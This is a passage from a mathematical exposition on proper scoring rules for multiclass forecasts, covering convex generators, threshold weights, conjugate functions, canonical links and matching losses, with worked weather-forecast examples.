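The Tsallis family, named after the physicist Constantino Tsallis, equals the Brier score at α = 2 and approaches the log loss as α approaches 1. For α above 1, the penalty is at most α/(α − 1), which is 2 for the Brier score and 3 for α = 1.5. For α below 1, as for the log loss, a forecaster who gives probability zero to the class that occurs receives an infinite penalty. Someone who finds the log loss too severe and the Brier score too lenient about rare events can choose an α between 1 and 2.

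The spherical loss also belongs to a family. Gneiting and Raftery replace the length ‖p‖ with (Σ pⱼ^α)^(1/α) for any α above 1 and call the result the pseudospherical score. With suitable scaling, it too approaches the log loss as α falls to 1.

These generators don't change when classes trade places, so their losses treat all classes alike. A proper loss can also weight classes differently, for example when an error in the probability of rain matters ten times as much as the same error for sun or cloud. Giving each class a positive weight wⱼ in the Brier generator, G(p) = Σ wⱼ(pⱼ² − pⱼ), leads to the penalty wᵢ(1 − qᵢ)² + Σ wⱼqⱼ², where the sum is over the classes that did not occur. The excess loss is Σ wⱼ(pⱼ − qⱼ)². With weights (1, 1, 10), the expected loss of the overconfident forecast (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) exceeds that of the true probabilities by 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.23, compared with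 0.14 under equal weights. The loss remains strictly proper because the weighted generator is strictly convex.

### Kinks and ties

The 0-1 loss has the generator G(p) = max pⱼ − 1. Its graph over the triangle consists of three flat pieces, one for each top class, which meet in creases where two classes tie for first. Inside a piece, the graph has only one supporting plane. For any forecast that gives sun the highest probability, that plane is p₁ − 1, so the penalty is 0 if the day is sunny and 1 otherwise.

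At the forecast (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), sun and cloud tie, and every plane a·p₁ + (1 − a)·p₂ − 1 with a between 0 and 1 supports the graph there. The plane for a given a sets penalties of 1 − a for sun, a for cloud and 1 for rain. Choosing a = 1 resolves the tie in favour of sun, while a = 1/2 gives each class half credit, which is Gneiting and Raftery's convention. Giving both classes full credit, which makes the 0-1 loss improper, would require the plane p₁ + p₂ − 1. That plane has height −0.2 at the tie, where G is −0.6, so it cuts through the graph instead of supporting it.

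Decision problems with a limited number of options have generators of the same kind. For the garden party, G(p) is the larger of −(2p₂ + 10p₃) and −(3 + p₃), the negative expected costs of the garden and the marquee. Its two flat pieces meet at a crease, where the organiser is indifferent. The excess loss is the expected extra cost of picking the wrong option, and it is zero for any forecast on the same side of the crease as the truth. In *LEGENDRETRON*, Lam, Walder and colleagues (2023) reserve the term Bregman divergence for strictly proper losses because their definition requires a strictly convex generator. The formula for the excess loss holds whether or not the generator is strictly convex, provided g(q) is the subgradient the loss uses.

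Williamson and colleagues proved that two proper losses have the same Bayes risk exactly when they agree almost everywhere. Losses with the same Bayes risk can still differ at a kink. A convex function has a gradient at almost every point, and wherever the gradient exists there is only one supporting plane and so only one possible set of penalties. In the triangle, the points without a gradient have zero total area, like the creases of the 0-1 loss. Conversely, if two proper losses agree almost everywhere, so do their Bayes risks, which must then agree everywhere because they are continuous.

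If the Bayes risk is differentiable, the generator determines the loss at every forecast. Williamson and colleagues also showed that, inside the simplex, the Bayes risk is differentiable exactly when the loss is continuous. The log, Brier, spherical and Tsallis losses are all continuous there, so their generators determine them completely. For the 0-1 loss, the exceptions are forecasts where classes tie for first place. These have zero area but can matter in practice because people round. Forecasts in multiples of 0.1 often tie, so the tie rule can affect a comparison between forecasters.

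### Straight lines through the simplex

The convex function G also explains order sensitivity, the property that moving a forecast away from the truth p along a straight line never lowers the expected loss. Along such a line, G is a convex curve, and the expected loss of a forecast q is minus the height at p of the curve's tangent at q. If a forecast r lies further along the line than q, the tangent at r is no higher than the curve at q, and its slope away from p is at least that of the tangent at q. The tangent at r is therefore no higher at p than the tangent at q, so the expected loss of r is at least that of q.

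Order sensitivity means that, for a strictly proper loss, a small step from a wrong forecast towards the true distribution lowers the expected loss. So if no small change to a forecast lowers its expected loss, the forecast equals the true distribution. This holds only if the forecast can be changed freely, and a trained model's forecasts can't be.

Williamson and colleagues also use lines to reduce any number of classes to two. Given two points a and b on the boundary of the simplex, a coin determines whether the weather follows b, with probability η, or a, with probability 1 − η. The overall probabilities are a + η(b − a). A forecaster who knows a and b only has to forecast the coin, so the original loss gives a two-class loss. Its penalty for a forecast η is b·ℓ(a + η(b − a)) if the coin gives b and a·ℓ(a + η(b − a)) if it gives a. The original loss is proper exactly when every two-class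 loss of this form is proper.

This reduction helps because differentiable two-class losses are easy to test for properness. Let ℓ₁(η) be the penalty if the event happens and ℓ₀(η) the penalty if it does not. The loss is proper exactly when −ℓ₁′(η)/(1 − η) and ℓ₀′(η)/η are equal and non-negative for every η between 0 and 1. On the edge between certain sun and certain cloud, where the forecast is (η, 1 − η, 0), the absolute loss is 2(1 − η) for sun and 2η for cloud. The two ratios are then 2/(1 − η) and 2/η, which agree only at η = 1/2, so the absolute loss is not proper.

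A single failure shows that a loss is improper, but a loss can pass on every edge and still be improper. Suppose we subtract 10q₁q₂q₃ from the Brier score, whichever class occurs. On every edge one of the probabilities is 0, so the extra term vanishes and the loss passes the test. But it fails inside the triangle. For example, if the true distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the truthful forecast has an expected loss of 0.62 − 0.30 = 0.32, while the uniform forecast has a lower expected loss of about 0.667 − 0.370 = 0.296.

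### Two classes: a weight for every threshold

With two classes, proper losses have a second description, which shows whose decisions a loss reflects. Suppose a user acts when q, the forecast probability of class 1, is at least some threshold c. The user loses 1 − c by failing to act when class 1 occurs, and c by acting when it does not. Acting is then the better choice exactly when the true probability of class 1 is above c. This gives a cost-weighted 0-1 loss for every c between 0 and 1.

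Every two-class proper loss, apart from constants and some technical conditions on continuity, is a weighted mix of these. Mark Schervish proved this in 1989. The weight on threshold c is w(c) = G″(c), the curvature of the generator. To see why, differentiate the theorem's formula for two classes, which gives

ℓ₁′(q) = −(1 − q)G″(q) and ℓ₀′(q) = qG″(q).

For a fair loss, ℓ₁(1) = 0 and ℓ₀(0) = 0, so integrating gives

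ℓ₁(q) = ∫ (1 − c)w(c) dc from q to 1, and ℓ₀(q) = ∫ c·w(c) dc from 0 to q.

The first integral adds up the losses of users with thresholds above q, who did not act when they should have. The second adds up the losses of users with thresholds below q, who acted needlessly. Where G has a kink, the weight has a point mass equal to the jump in slope. The loss is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has positive weight.

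If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, only users with thresholds c between p and q choose wrongly, and each loses |p − c| on average. The excess loss D(p, q) is therefore the integral of |p − c|w(c) between p and q. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log loss and the proper loss behind boosting put more weight near 0 and 1.

| Loss | Penalty if class 1 occurs | Weight w(c) | Weight at c = 0.5 | Weight at c = 0.01 |
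|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2(1 − q)² | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Log | −log q | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 4 | 101 |
| Boosting | √((1 − q)/q) | ½(c(1 − c))^(−3/2) | 4 | 508 |

These weights make Selten's complaint about small probabilities precise. Under the log loss, a forecast of 0.01 when the truth is 0.02 has an excess loss of 0.0039, about twenty times the excess from a forecast of 0.50 when the truth is 0.51. Under the Brier score, the excess is 0.0002 in both cases. Neither weighting is wrong in itself. The log loss suits situations where many users would act on a 1% chance, as they might with a dangerous disease. Buja and colleagues used the weight function to design losses, with a parametric family that includes all three losses in the table.

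The weight function also determines which losses based on the gap between outcome and forecast are proper. Prati and Johari consider losses that treat each label as a yes-or-no event and apply a function φ to this gap. They use Savage's theorem to show that such a loss is proper exactly when φ′(t)/t takes the same value at t and 1 − t. For squared error, the ratio is always 2, so the loss is proper. Convexity of φ is neither sufficient nor necessary. The function φ(t) = t⁴ is convex, but its ratio, 4t², is not symmetric about 1/2, so the loss is improper. For φ(t) = 4t³ − 3t⁴, the ratio is 12t(1 − t), which is symmetric about 1/2, and the loss is strictly proper even though φ is concave for t > 2/3.

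Schervish used the representation to compare forecasters. If one forecaster's average loss is no higher than another's at every threshold, it is also no higher under every proper loss that is a mix of the threshold losses. A plot of each forecaster's average loss against the threshold can therefore show whether the choice of proper loss matters for a comparison.

### Three classes or more: no short list of building blocks

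With more than two classes, curvature still controls the loss, but it is a matrix instead of a number. Reid, Williamson and Sun (2012), in *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses*, showed that in reduced coordinates the gradient of ℓᵢ at q is −H(q)(eᵢ − q), where H(q) is the matrix of second derivatives of G. With two classes, H(q) is the weight w(q), and any non-negative function can serve as a weight. With three classes, H(q) has three separate entries, and a designer can't choose them freely at each point because they are all second derivatives of the same function. For example, the rate at which H₁₁ changes with q₂ must equal the rate at which H₁₂ changes with q₁.

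A fair proper loss is extremal if it can be written as an average of two fair proper losses only when both are multiples of it. Extremal losses are the ones needed to build other losses as mixtures. With two classes, they are the cost-weighted 0-1 losses, each identified by its threshold.

A user who can abstain either names the class, with a loss of 1 if the name is wrong, or abstains, with a fixed loss. With two classes and a fixed loss of 0.4, the user abstains when the forecast is between 0.4 and 0.6, so G has kinks at those points. The resulting loss is the sum of the cost-weighted losses with thresholds 0.4 and 0.6. For instance, a forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.4 whichever class occurs, because it is on the wrong side of one threshold.

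With three classes and a fee of 0.6, the user abstains when no class has a probability of at least 0.4. G has a flat triangular piece in the middle, for abstaining, and three flat pieces around it. Three creases bound the inner triangle, and another runs from each of its corners to an edge of the simplex. If this loss were a mix of two others, both generators could bend only along these six creases, because a mix of two convex functions is flat only where both are flat. Three creases with different directions meet at each corner of the inner triangle, and the flat pieces fit together there only if the sharpness of those creases is in fixed proportions. Since the creases all connect, the sharpness of one determines the sharpness of the rest. Both generators are therefore multiples of G, and the loss is extremal.

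So adding one option for the user created a new building block, whereas with two classes it only combined two old ones. The pattern of creases can be as intricate as desired. Williamson and colleagues used Efim Bronshtein's 1978 theorem about convex functions to prove that with three or more classes the extremal losses are dense among all fair proper losses. This means that every fair proper loss, including the smooth Brier score, is the limit of a sequence of extremal losses at almost every forecast.

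With three or more classes, a general theorem still makes every proper loss a mixture of extremal ones, but there are too many extremal losses for this to be of much use, and no weight function over a few parameters describes all the proper losses. The simple test for comparing forecasters also no longer works. With two classes, a single curve shows how a forecaster performs under every proper loss, but with three, one forecaster can be better than another for every user who must name a class, however that user weighs the possible errors, and still be worse for a user who may also abstain.

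### What a designer can still do

A designer can choose from a manageable subset of proper losses instead of describing them all. Williamson and colleagues give two families of extremal losses, each parameterized by a point c inside the simplex. In one, the user names a class i and incurs a loss of 1/(1 − cᵢ) if another class occurs. In the other, the user bets against a class i and incurs a loss of 1/cᵢ if it occurs. Any weighted mixture of these losses, over both families and all values of c, is a fair proper loss. The mixtures don't include every proper loss, but they let the designer decide which of these users the loss should serve.

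Another approach starts from the edges of the simplex, where only two classes are possible and the two-class theory applies in full. Choose a two-class Bayes risk Bᵢⱼ for each pair of classes i and j. Then

B(p) = the sum over all pairs of (pᵢ + pⱼ)·Bᵢⱼ(pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ))

is concave and agrees with the chosen functions on every edge, so −B is a valid generator. The penalty when class i occurs is the sum of its two-class penalties against each of the other classes, computed as if only those two were possible.

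For example, suppose every pair uses the two-class Brier score. The penalty when class i occurs is the sum of 2(qⱼ/(qᵢ + qⱼ))² over the other classes j. If both probabilities in a pair are zero, the ratio can be set to any fixed value. For the truthful weather forecast, the penalties are about 0.44 for sun, 1.10 for cloud and 1.74 for rain, and the expected loss is about 0.90. The ordinary Brier score has the same Bayes risk on every edge, but its Bayes risk at this point is 0.62. The Bayes risk on the edges therefore doesn't determine the loss in the interior. Adding any concave function that is zero on all the edges to the Bayes risk gives the Bayes risk of another proper loss with the same behaviour on pairs.

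The pairwise construction is useful when some confusions matter more than others. If mistaking rain for cloud does three times the harm of the other confusions, the designer can multiply the function for that pair by 3 and leave the others unchanged. The construction needs one function per pair, which means 3 for three classes but 45 for ten, so with many classes the designer would have to give most pairs the same function. In each case it is easier to start from the Bayes risk, as Williamson and colleagues recommend, than to choose the K penalties directly. Any concave function can serve as the Bayes risk, and the theorem then gives the penalties, whereas penalties chosen directly would have to be checked for consistency along every line through the simplex.

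## Conjugate functions and the canonical link

The generator G is a function of probabilities, but a model produces raw scores. The Legendre-Fenchel conjugate of G, written G*, contains the same information as G, but as a function of raw scores. The gradient of G* maps raw scores to a forecast, and the penalty for each outcome is G* at those scores minus that outcome's raw score.

We use reduced coordinates, so with three classes G is a function of q₁ and q₂, and v has one entry for sun and one for cloud. With K classes, a product such as v·q has K−1 terms.

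### The conjugate

The conjugate of G at the scores v is

G*(v) = the largest value of v·q − G(q) over all forecasts q.

The term v·q is large when q puts most of its probability on classes with high scores. The term −G(q), the Bayes risk, is large when q is uncertain. The best q balances the two. Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, call v·q the affinity term and G(q) the confidence term.

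The two-class Brier score has the generator G(q) = 2q² − 2q, where q is the probability of class 1. For the score v = 1, the conjugate G*(1) is the largest value of q − (2q² − 2q) = 3q − 2q², which is 1.125 and occurs at q = 0.75.

Geometrically, G*(v) is how far the straight line through the origin with slope v must drop until no part of it is above the graph of G. For v = 1, the line drops by 1.125 and touches the graph at q = 0.75. Its height is then −1.125 at q = 0 and −0.125 at q = 1. As with every proper loss, reversing the signs of these heights gives the penalties for the forecast 0.75, which are 1.125 if class 2 occurs and 0.125 if class 1 occurs. So G*(v) is the penalty when the reference class, class 2, occurs. With more classes, the line becomes a plane with slopes v, and G*(v) is still how far it must drop.

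For each fixed q, the quantity v·q − G(q) is linear in v. G* is the upper envelope of these linear functions, so it is convex for the same reason that G is.

Because G*(v) is a maximum, no forecast can exceed it, which gives the Fenchel-Young inequality:

G(q) + G*(v) ≥ v·q for every q and v.

The two sides are equal exactly when q is a maximiser, which means that the plane with slopes v touches the graph of G at q. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) pairs this inequality with a theorem on double conjugation, which states that the conjugate of G* is G if G is convex and does not jump upwards at the boundary of the simplex. Under those conditions, G* determines G, and with it the proper loss.

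### Why the gradients are inverse maps

Suppose G is strictly convex and has gradient v at the forecast q. The tangent plane at q touches the graph nowhere else, so q is the only maximiser and G*(v) = v·q − G(q). For any other scores w, the maximum G*(w) is at least the value that q attains:

G*(w) ≥ w·q − G(q) = G*(v) + q·(w − v).

The right-hand side is a plane in w with slopes q. It touches G* at v and is never above it, so q is a subgradient of G* at v. The maximiser is unique, so q is the only subgradient and ∇G*(v) = q. The gradient of G maps forecasts to scores, and the gradient of G* maps those scores back to the same forecasts.

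This argument starts from a forecast. To start from arbitrary scores instead, we need a further condition to ensure that the gradient at some forecast equals those scores. *Bregman geometry in regular exponential families* (Fall, Barat and Dobigeon, 2026) gives the standard definition of a function of Legendre type, which goes back to R. Tyrrell Rockafellar. A convex function is of Legendre type if it is differentiable and strictly convex in the interior of its domain, and the length of its gradient grows without limit as the point approaches the boundary. A function is of Legendre type exactly when its conjugate is, and the gradient of each then maps the interior of its domain one-to-one onto the interior of the other's domain.

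Each of the conditions rules out a different failure:

- If G has a kink, one forecast has many slopes. This happens to the 0-1 loss wherever two classes tie for first place.
- If G has a flat piece, many forecasts share one gradient. Under the 0-1 loss, every forecast that puts sun first has the gradient (1, 0).
- If G is not steep at the boundary, some scores are not the gradient of any forecast. The slopes of the Brier generator lie between −2 and 2, so no forecast has the scores (5, 0).

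The simplex is bounded, so G*(v) is finite for every v. If G is of Legendre type, every list of K−1 real numbers is therefore the gradient of G at exactly one forecast in the interior. The log loss satisfies all the conditions for Legendre type, while the Brier score and the spherical loss fail only the steepness condition. For these two losses, the gradient of G is still one-to-one, but it reaches only a bounded set of scores. A later section covers scores outside that set.

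Without steepness, the set of reachable scores may not be convex. *A note on the Artstein-Avidan-Milman's generalized Legendre transforms* (2025) repeats an example from Rockafellar, the function ¼(x²/y + x² + y²) for y > 0. It is strictly convex, but its gradients fill the region above a downward-curving parabola, which includes (1, −0.9) and (−1, −0.9) but not their midpoint (0, −0.9). The note adds that, for functions of several variables, the usual theorems of calculus guarantee only that a map can be inverted locally. If a function is of Legendre type, its gradient map has a global inverse.

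Lam and colleagues define a "Legendre function" more simply, as any continuously differentiable, strictly convex function on the whole space. The steepness condition does not apply there because the space has no boundary, but it matters for G because the simplex has a boundary.

### The canonical link

The canonical link of a proper loss is the gradient of its generator in reduced coordinates:

v = ∇G(q), with inverse q = ∇G*(v).

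Williamson and colleagues write it as minus the gradient of the Bayes risk, which is the same thing.

The scores have a direct meaning in terms of penalties. The tangent plane at q has height −ℓ_K(q) over the reference corner and −ℓᵢ(q) over corner i. Moving from the reference corner to corner i raises coordinate i by 1 and leaves the others alone, so the slope in that direction is the difference in height:

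vᵢ = ℓ_K(q) − ℓᵢ(q).

The score for sun is thus the penalty if it rains minus the penalty if it is sunny. For the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the Brier penalties are 0.38 for sun, 0.78 for cloud and 0.98 for rain, so the scores are 0.98 − 0.38 = 0.6 for sun and 0.98 − 0.78 = 0.2 for cloud.

If the generator is steep, its gradient grows without limit at the boundary. By this formula, some difference between penalties then does too, and so must some penalty. Conversely, suppose some penalty becomes infinite at the boundary. The average of the penalties under q is −G(q), which stays finite, so the penalty for any class that keeps substantial probability also stays finite. The difference between the two penalties therefore grows without limit, and so does the gradient. A strictly proper loss with a smooth generator is thus of Legendre type exactly when, at every boundary point, some penalty tends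 to infinity. In the Tsallis family, the losses with α below 1 meet this condition and those with α above 1 do not.

Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies its canonical link by the same constant, and adding kᵢ to the penalty for each class i shifts vᵢ by k_K − kᵢ for every forecast. For two classes, *All your loss are belong to Bayes* (2020) accordingly describes the canonical link as unique up to multiplication or addition by a scalar.

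With two classes, the slope of the link is G″(q), which is the weight w(q) that the loss places on users with threshold q. A fixed step in the raw score therefore changes the probability less where more users have thresholds nearby.

*Proper-Composite Loss Functions in Arbitrary Dimensions* (2019) extends the construction from a finite number of classes to general probability distributions. The canonical link then maps between a space of loss functions and its dual space of measures, and finding the link still means inverting the gradient of a convex function.

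### The canonical loss

The canonical loss applies a proper loss to raw scores through its own canonical link. Its formula follows from the lowered plane. The plane with slopes v has height −G*(v) over the reference corner, and its height over corner i is greater by vᵢ. Reversing the signs gives

- penalty G*(v) − vᵢ if class i occurs, for i from 1 to K−1;
- penalty G*(v) if the reference class K occurs.

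Lam and colleagues prove the same formula by integrating the gradient of the loss, which determines each penalty only up to an additive constant. The heights of the plane fix the constants, provided G is exactly the negative of the Bayes risk.

For the log loss, G(q) is the sum of qⱼ log qⱼ over the three classes. With q₂ fixed, q₃ falls by the same amount that q₁ rises, so the slope is (log q₁ + 1) − (log q₃ + 1), and the link is v₁ = log(q₁/q₃). Similarly, v₂ = log(q₂/q₃). Inverting the link gives q₁ = q₃ exp(v₁) and q₂ = q₃ exp(v₂). The three probabilities sum to 1, so q₃ = 1/(1 + exp(v₁) + exp(v₂)). The inverse link is therefore softmax with the reference score fixed at 0. The penalty when class 3 occurs is −log q₃, so G*(v) = log(1 + exp(v₁) + exp(v₂)).

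For the Brier score, the link is vᵢ = 2(qᵢ − q₃). Because the probabilities sum to 1, adding the equations for sun and cloud gives q₃ = 1/3 − (v₁ + v₂)/6, and then qᵢ = q₃ + vᵢ/2. Substituting these probabilities into v·q − G(q) gives the conjugate. The table gives the values of both losses at the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

| | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Link vᵢ | log(qᵢ/q₃) | 2(qᵢ − q₃) |
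| Conjugate G*(v) | log(1 + exp(v₁) + exp(v₂)) | 2/3 + (v₁ + v₂)/3 + (v₁² − v₁v₂ + v₂²)/6 |
| Scores | (0.916, 0.405) | (0.6, 0.2) |
| G* at these scores | ln 5 = 1.609 | 0.98 |
| Loss if sunny | 1.609 − 0.916 = 0.693 | 0.98 − 0.6 = 0.38 |
| Loss if cloudy | 1.609 − 0.405 = 1.204 | 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78 |
| Loss if rainy | 1.609 | 0.98 |

Calculating the losses directly gives the same numbers. For the log loss, −ln 0.5 = 0.693, −ln 0.3 = 1.204 and −ln 0.2 = 1.609. The Brier losses are the truthful forecaster's penalties from the start of the weather example. The formula for the Brier conjugate holds only for scores that correspond to a probability vector.

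If the true probabilities are p, the expected canonical loss is G*(v) − v·p. By double conjugation, the largest value of v·p − G*(v) over all scores is G(p), so the lowest expected loss is −G(p), the Bayes risk. The scores ∇G(p) attain it, which confirms that the loss is still proper when we write it in terms of raw scores. The excess over the minimum is

G(p) + G*(v) − v·p,

which is the gap in the Fenchel-Young inequality. The overconfident forecast (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has Brier scores v = (1.4, 0) and G*(v) = 1.46. Its expected loss is 1.46 − 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.76, and its excess over 0.62 is 0.14, as before.

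We can also compute the excess from the scores alone. Fall and colleagues recall that the Bregman divergence of G from p to q equals that of G* from the scores of q to the scores of p. In the example, the plane that touches G* at the true scores (0.6, 0.2) has slopes (0.5, 0.3). At (1.4, 0) its height is 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.32, which is again 0.14 below G*.

### Forecast minus outcome

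Write the outcome as a vector y in reduced coordinates, so that y is (1, 0) for sun, (0, 1) for cloud and (0, 0) for rain. The canonical loss is then G*(v) − v·y for every class. The gradient of G* is the forecast, so the gradient of the loss in the scores is

q − y,

the forecast minus the outcome. The generator does not appear in it. If the forecast is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the day turns out cloudy, the gradient is (0.8, −0.9) under the log loss, the Brier score and every other canonical loss. A small step against the gradient lowers the score for sun and raises the score for cloud. On average over the true probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the gradient is (0.3, −0.2), and it is zero only when the forecast is the truth.

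The gradient in the probabilities, −H(q)(eᵢ − q), is less simple because H(q), the matrix of second derivatives of G, varies from loss to loss. Changing variables from probabilities to scores divides the gradient by the rate at which the scores change with the probabilities. The canonical link is the gradient of G, so that rate is also H(q), and the two cancel. Williamson and colleagues isolate this ratio for a general link and interpret it as the curvature of the Bayes risk relative to the rate of change of the link, which for the canonical link is the identity matrix.

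The term v·y is linear in v, so the second derivatives of the loss are those of G* and don't depend on which class occurred. Because the gradients of G and G* are inverse maps, the matrix of second derivatives of G* is the inverse of H(q). At the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the matrices are as follows.

| Loss | Second derivatives of G | Second derivatives of the loss in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 7, 5 / 5, 8.33 | 0.25, −0.15 / −0.15, 0.21 |
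| Brier | 4, 2 / 2, 4 | 0.333, −0.167 / −0.167, 0.333 |

Each cell gives the two rows of a matrix. The Brier matrices are the same at every forecast, while the log loss matrices vary. Both losses are convex in the scores, as all canonical losses are, and this convexity affects how easily a computer can minimise them.

Williamson and colleagues omit a minus sign from both the gradient and the second derivative when they specialise their results to the canonical link, although their general formula and convexity result include it. Reid and colleagues had published the same simplification four years earlier.

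Under a canonical link, the second derivatives of the loss don't depend on the outcome, so two standard fitting algorithms, Newton's method and Fisher scoring, take identical steps. Newton's method uses the second derivatives at the observed outcomes. Fisher scoring, which is common in statistics, replaces them with their expected values.

### One score for each class

Neural networks usually produce K scores instead of K−1. The conjugate is defined the same way, except that v·q sums over all K classes and q ranges over the full simplex. The penalty when class i occurs is G*(v) − vᵢ for every class, so no class serves as a reference. Fixing v_K at 0 recovers the formulas with a reference class.

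As with softmax, adding a constant c to every score leaves the forecast unchanged for any generator. It also raises G*(v) by c, so each penalty G*(v) − vᵢ stays the same. The scores in reduced coordinates are the differences vᵢ − v_K. For the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the Brier scores could be (0.6, 0.2, 0) or, more symmetrically, twice the probabilities, (1, 0.6, 0.4). With the second choice, G* is 1.38 and the penalties are again 0.38, 0.78 and 0.98.

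Amid, Warmuth and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences*, show how the constant enters the calculation of the forecast. They differentiate the generator as if the K probabilities could vary freely. At the best forecast, the score of each class equals the generator's slope in that class's probability plus a number λ, which is shared by all classes and makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the Brier score the slopes are 2qᵢ, so qᵢ = (vᵢ − λ)/2. The scores (1, 0.6, 0.4) give λ = 0 and the scores (0.6, 0.2, 0) give λ = −0.4, and both lead to the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). For the log loss, λ is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores, up to a constant, and the forecast is the softmax of the scores.

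The same method gives the inverse link when it has no closed formula. Amid and colleagues study a family of losses, each equal to a Tsallis loss up to a constant factor. They find λ by binary search or another iterative method, which they must run for every input.

Because of the free constant, the K-score version has no invertible link in the strict sense. Lam and colleagues conclude that the usual form of multinomial logistic regression, the standard linear model with softmax, is not a generalised linear model. It becomes one if we drop the redundant score. The choice of reference class doesn't affect which forecasts a linear model can represent, but it can affect the fitted model if training also penalises large weights, because the size of the weights depends on which score is fixed at 0.

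### Exponential families and generalised linear models

In generalised linear models, the canonical link comes from the distribution of the outcome. Many standard distributions, including the normal, Poisson and binomial, belong to exponential families. In such a family, the probability or density of the outcome y is

exp(θ·y − ψ(θ)) times a factor that depends only on y.

Here θ is the natural parameter, and ψ is the log-partition function, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. The gradient of ψ at θ is the mean of y, and its matrix of second derivatives is the covariance of y. Fall and colleagues show that ψ is of Legendre type when the set of allowed parameters is open and y has no redundant components. The gradient of the conjugate of ψ therefore maps means back to natural parameters. This map is the canonical link of the generalised linear model, in which θ is a weighted sum of the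 inputs. For Poisson counts, ψ(θ) = exp(θ), so the mean is exp(θ) and the canonical link is the logarithm.

Let y be the class label in reduced coordinates. Its probability under softmax is exp(v·y − log(1 + exp(v₁) + exp(v₂))), which has the exponential-family form with θ = v. The log-partition function is the conjugate G* of the log-loss generator. The log loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, G*(v) − v·y. The matrix with entries 0.25, −0.15 and 0.21 is the covariance of the indicators for sun and cloud. For instance, 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of the indicator of an event with probability 0.5. The K indicators always sum to 1, so one score must be dropped to meet the requirement of no redundant components.

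The two meanings of "canonical link" coincide only for the log loss. In the regression sense, a label with K classes has only one canonical link, the log-ratio, because it has only one distribution family, the categorical. In the theory of proper losses, every strictly proper loss with a differentiable generator has its own canonical link. The gradient has the same form in both cases, forecast minus outcome, and this is what Buja and colleagues meant when they applied the term to every proper scoring rule.

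The probabilistic interpretation does not carry over to the Brier score. If a penalty is minus the logarithm of a probability, then exp(−penalty), summed over the classes, must equal 1. At the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the log loss gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1, but the Brier score gives 0.68 + 0.46 + 0.38 = 1.52. At (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) the Brier sum is about 1.41, so no constant factor makes the sum 1 for every forecast. The second derivatives of the Brier conjugate are also not the covariance of the label. Where it is quadratic, the Brier conjugate is, up to a constant, the log-partition function of a normal distribution, which is a reasonable model for measurement errors but not for a label that is either sun, cloud or rain.

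Boosting minimises a composite loss whose link is not canonical. Its exponential penalty combines a proper loss with the link ½ log(q/(1 − q)), which is half the link used in logistic regression. The canonical link of that proper loss is the difference between its penalties for the two outcomes, (2q − 1)/√(q(1 − q)). At q = 0.8, the link that boosting uses gives a score of 0.69 and the canonical link gives 1.5.

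Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks*, design a two-class loss for a particular use and then derive its link. They estimate the effect of a treatment from data in which some people were likelier than others to receive it. The estimate divides each person's outcome by the predicted probability of the treatment that the person actually received, so errors near 0 and 1 do the most harm. They bound the resulting error and choose the weight function that matches the curvature of the bound. Up to a constant factor, the weight is

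w(q) = 1/q² + 1/q³ + 1/(1 − q)² + 1/(1 − q)³.

Integrating it gives the loss's canonical link, which is proportional to (1 + 1/(1 − q))² − (1 + 1/q)². This link is much steeper than the log-odds, which remains the canonical link in the regression sense because the outcome is binary. In the reported benchmarks, models trained with this loss and link gave more accurate treatment effect estimates than models trained with the log loss.

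### Matching losses

Researchers in online learning, where a model updates after every example, reached canonical losses from the opposite direction. They started with an increasing function h that turns a score into a prediction, then looked for the loss that matches it. Shamir and Warmuth's *Selective Matching Losses* (2025) credits the idea to papers from 1995 by Peter Auer, David Helmbold and their colleagues and from 1997 by Jyrki Kivinen and Manfred Warmuth. Kivinen and Warmuth's *Relative loss bounds for multidimensional regression problems* (2001) covers predictions with several components.

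With two classes, the matching loss is an area. Let p be the target probability and v_p the score for which h(v_p) = p. The loss of the score v is the area between the curve h and the horizontal line at height p, from v_p to v. Its derivative in v is h(v) − p, the prediction minus the target. If h is the gradient of G*, the area is

G*(v) − G*(v_p) − p(v − v_p),

which is the Bregman divergence of G* between the two scores, and so the excess loss.

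For example, let h be the two-class softmax, h(v) = 1/(1 + exp(−v)), and suppose class 1 occurs. The target is 1, which h approaches only as the score v goes to infinity. A forecast of 0.8 has the score log 4 = 1.386. The area between h and the line at height 1, to the right of 1.386, is log(1 + 1/4) = 0.223, which equals the log loss, −log 0.8.

For K classes, Amid and colleagues define the matching loss as the Bregman divergence of G from the label to the forecast, where the gradient of G* turns the scores into the forecast. The matching loss equals the canonical loss whenever the proper loss is fair, meaning that a certain and correct forecast has a penalty of zero. Otherwise the two differ by a constant for each class. In their own proposal, they deliberately take the generator from one member of their family and the inverse link from another, which gives a composite loss that is still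 proper but no longer canonical.

Matching losses also extend beyond probabilities. Shamir and Warmuth allow any non-decreasing h, including the hyperbolic sine, which is unbounded above and below. They make h steep where accurate scores matter most, such as among the top items in a ranking. Such a loss is proper in a broader sense, since the expected loss is lowest when h at the predicted score equals the average of h over the observed scores.

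Shamir and Warmuth call the map h from scores to probabilities the link, so softmax is a link in their terminology. In generalised linear models, and in the work of Williamson and colleagues, the link instead maps probabilities to scores, and softmax is an inverse link.

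## What the link changes and what it leaves alone

Reid et al. and Williamson et al. recommend choosing the proper loss for its statistical properties and the link for ease of computation. This separation is exact when each input is considered on its own, but it is weaker for the models people train in practice.

### The same penalties under different scores

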